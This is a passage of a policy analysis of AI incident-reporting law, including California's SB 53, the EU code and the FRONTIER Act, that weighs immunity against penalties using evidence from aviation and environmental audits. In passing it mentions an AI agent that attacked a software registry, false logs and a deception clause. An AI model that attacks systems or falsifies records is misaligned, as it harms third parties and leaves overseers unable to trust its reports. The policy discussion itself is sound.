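Companies have also exploited a precise exemption. Some American states excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. According to a 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim summarize, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

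A company can also avoid the choice by not investigating. An unread transcript does not start California's 15-day clock, and without an inquiry there are no records of its findings and no employees who know the answer. This lowers both the chance of discovery and the expected penalty for silence. Automated monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem, because people often notice what software misses. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. A company that wanted to know less could make it harder for staff and customers to report problems, though this might violate its framework or the European code.

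Low numbers of reports are hard to interpret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns that the number of reports cannot measure how many serious incidents have occurred, because most of the provisions it examined leave the trigger for reporting, the deadline or both undefined. The AI Act's duty for general-purpose models requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. If OES's first annual summary lists no incidents, that could mean that models are safe, that companies are afraid to report, or that the definition of an incident is narrow.

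### Evidence from aviation

The best-known test of protected reporting took place in Denmark, where pilots used to file reports without protection against publicity or prosecution. In 1997 a freedom-of-information ruling or request forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of some reports, and the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to one of its presentations (Christensen, 2007).

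Denmark's parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. It made reporting compulsory, kept reports confidential and barred prosecuting individuals based on what they reported. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that the law also made breaching that confidentiality a punishable offense.

Over the next two years, reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24%, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, and many were of a type nobody had reported before. These reports revealed a recurring danger of aircraft or vehicles straying onto runways, which the authority and the companies involved then tried to reduce.

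The evidence is weaker than it looks. The law introduced a legal duty to report, confidentiality and immunity at the same time, so the figures cannot show which of them increased reporting. Some of the increase may also have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If flight reports were still at their 1998 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have left them about 12% below their 1996 level, although the two Danish sources may not count the same reports.

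A Dutch case better isolates the effect of fearing prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its takeoff in Amsterdam when its pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The prosecution apparently still discouraged reporting. The aviation journalist Moxon wrote that reports from controllers fell by 50%, and quoted the head of the Dutch air traffic service as saying that it was "still suffering because of it".

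Other accounts agree but add little evidence. Dekker and Laursen write that every system that became confidential saw a huge increase in reports, but one of their two examples appears to be Danish air traffic control again. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, blamed poor incident reporting on the lack of legal protection in most European states. This was an informed opinion rather than a comparison between countries, and Eurocontrol wanted more protection.

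Protection does not guarantee reporting. The American railroad regulator copied the FAA's protected reporting system and had NASA run its version too, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, reviews reporting systems in health, transportation and digital security and concludes that voluntary systems can suffer from underreporting even when they protect people who report.

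### Evidence from companies

American environmental law offers a closer comparison, because AI developers are companies rather than individuals like pilots and controllers. Since 1995, more than 10,000 organizations have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities under the EPA's audit policy, according to the National Law Review. Many of the disclosures concern minor matters such as missing paperwork. About 55% of the violations fell under a law that mainly requires companies to report the chemicals they store and release. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big field, small potatoes* (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found on its own, and questioned the agency's claims of success.

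Some states went further than the EPA and made companies' internal audits privileged or gave immunity for violations that the companies disclosed. In *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (1999), Stoner and Miller report that the conference's survey found these laws had no effect on how much companies audited themselves or disclosed. Stoner and Miller both worked for the EPA, which had an interest in defending its own policy.

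Guerrero and Innes studied pollution rather than reports, using state-level industry data from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently because companies audited themselves more. Sweeping immunity increased it because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. This result is the most useful one for drafting an AI clause because it suggests that the amount of protection matters more than whether a law offers any.

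The model implies that companies should disclose more when discovery is more likely, but research on the EPA's policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions led more companies to use it. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer accidental toxic releases, and that regulators watched them less closely. They found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but no evidence of either among those with a history of violations.

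Data-breach laws show that compulsory reporting can have benefits without immunity. Kesari found that identity-theft complaints from consumers fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to notify the state's attorney general of a breach. The prospect of reporting to an enforcer may have made companies more careful, but the study measured complaints, so it cannot show how many breaches companies failed to report. Medical-device makers also report because the law requires it, and by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, they file 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. Gailmard and colleagues list liability protection in that system only for voluntary reporters.

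### What carries over to AI developers

The evidence from aviation supports protecting reports of small incidents much more than reports of serious ones. Denmark's system covered only events that had not led to an accident or an official "incident", while most parts of the American definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or other harm. The closest AI equivalent to the events Denmark covered is the near miss. Wei and Heim describe a consensus in the safety literature that reporting one's own near misses should not be punished, and they cite one estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

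The number of potential reporters also matters. Denmark had more than 6,000 license holders and thousands of reports a year, so an anonymous report could have come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an anonymous report about an agent that attacked a software registry would not stay anonymous for long. The statistics on EPA disclosures describe the average behavior of thousands of facilities, so they are weak evidence of what five or six AI companies will do.

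There are so few frontier AI developers that a single case could change how all of them behave. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack might discourage them from reporting, as the Amsterdam prosecution discouraged Dutch controllers, especially since the state relied partly on what OpenAI had disclosed. But it might encourage reporting if companies conclude that OpenAI would have fared worse by saying nothing.

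Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's system is the right model for AI. Competition makes developers reluctant to share information, incidents can occur in almost any industry, and the labor unions that help run some of the FAA's programs are virtually absent from AI companies.

The comparison may hold better for the fears of individual employees. An engineer who expects blame for the false logs may not tell the company about them, so the company cannot report them. Wei and Heim note that this fear also affects internal reporting when the law requires the organization to pass on reports with names attached. A rule that protected individual employees, as Danish law does, could help a developer learn of more incidents even if the developer itself remained liable. The state would give up very little, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize only companies.

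### Lost deterrence

The main objection to protection is that it makes violations cheaper. Suppose skipping the test saves a California developer $100,000, and an incident follows 10% of the time. If the developer stays silent about the incident, the state has a 30% chance of finding out. If no incident follows, the state still has a 5% chance of learning about the skipped test. The table shows the developer's expected penalty when it decides whether to skip the test.

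| Rule for developers that report | Does it report the incident? | Expected penalty for skipping the test | Does it skip the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | $105,000 | No |
| Penalty reduced by just over 40% | Yes | About $105,000 | No |
| Use immunity, with q = 0.5 | Yes | $95,000 | Yes |
| Derivative-use immunity, with q = 0.3 | Yes | $75,000 | Yes |
| Full immunity | Yes | $45,000 | Yes |

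Only the discount produces a report without encouraging the violation. This is a simple case of Kaplow and Shavell's result, and it agrees with the finding that limited immunity reduced pollution while sweeping immunity increased it. But the discount is hard to set correctly, because the state must estimate the chance that it would have discovered the incident without a report, and that chance is hardest to estimate for incidents that leave no trace.

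The objection is weaker in California than in Europe. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so launching a model a day early could be worth more than the maximum penalty for skipping a test. California would give up little deterrence by waiving that penalty. A European fine of up to €300 million could change a company's decisions, so immunity from it would be a much larger concession.

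Opponents of immunity can also argue that the state should punish silence more heavily instead. If California adopted the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the maximum penalty for 30 days of silence would be $30 million, and the threshold for one underlying violation would fall from 0.5 to about 0.03. Kaplow and Shavell's model also supports this approach, because in it the best penalty for people who do not report is the highest one available. But a heavy penalty works only if a court agrees that the event was reportable, so it also gives the developer more reason to read the definition narrowly or not to look for incidents.

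### Strategic confession and the interests of victims

Immunity gives a developer a reason to confess to as much as possible. If derivative-use immunity covers everything in a report, a company that expects an investigation could report every rule it has broken and then argue that all the evidence against it came from the report. A legislature could limit protection to violations that help explain the incident, deny it once an investigation has begun, and refuse it to repeat offenders, as the FAA does for pilots with a recent violation.

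The usual reply to both objections is an exception for reckless or deliberate conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, describes a safe harbor for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. They can receive a lower penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A developer that skipped the test to meet a launch date might not qualify, as under the FAA's waiver.

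The exception keeps the deterrent where it is most justified but weakens the incentive to report. The developer that knows why it skipped the test has the information regulators and other companies most need, yet it would be the least sure of protection. If it sees a 40% chance that the state will call its conduct reckless, q is 0.4 and California's threshold is 0.2. That is much better than 0.5, but a company that puts its chance of discovery at 10% would still not report.

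Victims have a different complaint, that a promise of leniency from the state should not settle a bereaved family's claim or keep the report from the family. Protecting reports only from government penalties would meet that complaint. But lawsuits may cost a large developer far more than a state fine, so much of what discourages reporting would remain. This limited protection would still make sense for incidents without a victim, such as most near misses and some cases under the deception clause.

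### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on AI incident reporting mostly propose ways to avoid choosing between immunity and punishment. Wei and Heim propose separate systems for learning and accountability, because a single system for both will deter the people whose reports it needs. They also worry that cooperation as close as the FAA's with airlines could let AI companies capture their regulator. Gailmard and colleagues would require developers to report a narrow set of severe events and leave less serious ones to voluntary reports, because they think a reporting duty works only if complying is in developers' interests. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to anonymize and combine companies' reports would lower q, because investigators would not know which company to investigate.

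Others put more weight on outside scrutiny. Hochberg argues that developers should report incidents, near misses and the fixes they applied to an independent body, and that these decisions cannot be left to developers alone. Sidhu and colleagues want common monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template, which would give developers less room to classify an incident as not reportable.

In Congress, Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act relies mainly on protecting reports, while the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on penalizing failure to report. Under the model, either approach could leave a developer better off reporting than staying silent. The biggest difference is that Moran's bill would usually spare a developer that broke the law but reported honestly, while the FRONTIER Act would not.
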